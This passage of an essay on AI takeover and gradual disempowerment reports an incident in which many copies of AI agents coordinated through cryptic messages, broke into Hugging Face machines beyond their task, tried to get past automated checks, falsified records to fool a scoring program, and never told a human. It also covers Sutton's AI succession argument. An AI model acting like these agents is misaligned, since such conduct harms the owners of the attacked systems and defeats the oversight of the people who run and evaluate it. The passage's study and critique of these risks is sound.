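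This is good evidence for unity among a limited group of AIs. According to a shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026), a single internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and a second OpenAI model for only about 5%. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents understood each other's cryptic messages so quickly because they were copies of the same or similar models. The agents were also all taking the same kind of test, which many of them couldn't pass honestly. We can't tell from the incident whether their similarity or their shared situation mattered more. A better test of whether similarity is enough would use copies of one model with opposing clients, like the two halves of Rook. Models from rival companies would be better for testing whether AIs in general would join forces.

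It is harder to dismiss the fact that no agent told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, about 13 reports would be expected, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 500,000. Either the agents were much less likely than that to report anything, or their decisions were closely linked, and both may be true. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

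But staying silent isn't the same as conspiring against people. The investigators found that the agents thought often about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving humans. The agents also showed some restraint. One asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to get access to some data, and gave up the idea when another agent vetoed it because it would manipulate a person. A different agent avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it continued with the break-in.

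More often, the agents noticed an ethical problem and went ahead anyway. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but that the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. This is an ordinary excuse. It suggests indifference to the people whose systems the agents were breaking into, which Russell warned about, rather than hostility to humans.

The evidence has limits. The agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scoring program, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false output. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They found no war on humanity in the records, but they didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so they can't say that the same agents would be harmless with a different goal.

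### People and AIs on both sides

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model responsible for about 5% of the original activity, did most of this analysis. So some copies of the model took part in the incident, and others helped humans investigate it. This fits Barnett's third point, that an AI assigned to catch other AIs needn't join them, but it doesn't prove it, because the investigators admit they would have had trouble noticing if the model had misled them.

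Wars between people also put AIs on opposite sides. WTOP reports that in early 2021 Israel introduced a system named Gospel, which sorts through intelligence data and suggests targets for strikes. Russia and Ukraine both use drones with some AI guidance. If two states with AI weapons fought each other, each side would have both humans and AIs, just as both sides had robots in the wars before the revolt in *R.U.R.* Such a war could still get out of control. James Cameron told an interviewer in 2023 that once AI becomes a weapon, "you have no ability to de-escalate".

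Some people also welcome a future in which AIs take over from humanity. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession", and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he set out the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
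2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AIs, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument is close to the gorilla problem, but he thinks people could take pride in their successors, as parents do in their children. His first step also relies on humans being divided, since a united humanity could decide not to build its successors.

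The weak point in Sutton's argument is the claim that succession is inevitable. People have often disagreed about how to run the world and still managed to restrict a technology, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Even if succession were likely, that wouldn't make it good. Sutton can accept it only for himself, not for the people who would rather keep their place in the world.

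Hanson is also sympathetic to AI successors. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as including among our descendants "weird AI descendants" who would inherit things such as humour, love, democracy and law. The commenter asks how he knows they would inherit any of this, and whether he would also include genetically engineered, super-intelligent llamas. The first question is the more important one, because anyone who supports succession on the grounds that AIs would inherit what we value needs to check that they have. Sutton, Hanson and their critics are all human, and their disagreement about this may matter more than any disagreement between humans and AIs.

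### Losing power without a war

Ngo wrote in 2020 that AI might do lasting damage without a takeover, for instance by concentrating economic power. He gave such arguments little weight because few people had explored them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later explored one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humans could lose control of their future through many small changes, even if no AI seized power or plotted to do so.

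The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AIs did most of the work more cheaply, institutions would need people less and would have less reason to serve them. An organisation that kept humans in charge out of loyalty might lose to competitors that didn't. The changes could also reinforce each other, since companies that earned money with almost no employees could use it to influence laws and public opinion.

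AIs could displace people without acting as one side. Each AI could do exactly what its owner asked, and each owner could have a sensible reason for replacing another department. At first the main conflict would probably be between people who owned a great deal of AI and people who worked for a living. Later, even the owners might be unable to slow down without losing to someone else. Samuel Butler described something like this in 1863, when he feared that machines would gain supremacy simply because people came to depend on them.

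Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well people can protect themselves. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and AIs that serve people loyally could warn them about what was happening and help them organise. The argument also holds only if AI replaces human work very widely, since institutions would still depend on people wherever it didn't.

States funded largely by oil give some idea of what could happen, because they don't need to tax their citizens much. Several have used the oil money to buy off or repress their people. Norway has put much of its oil money into a public fund, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its people already had influence over the state before it gained another source of income.
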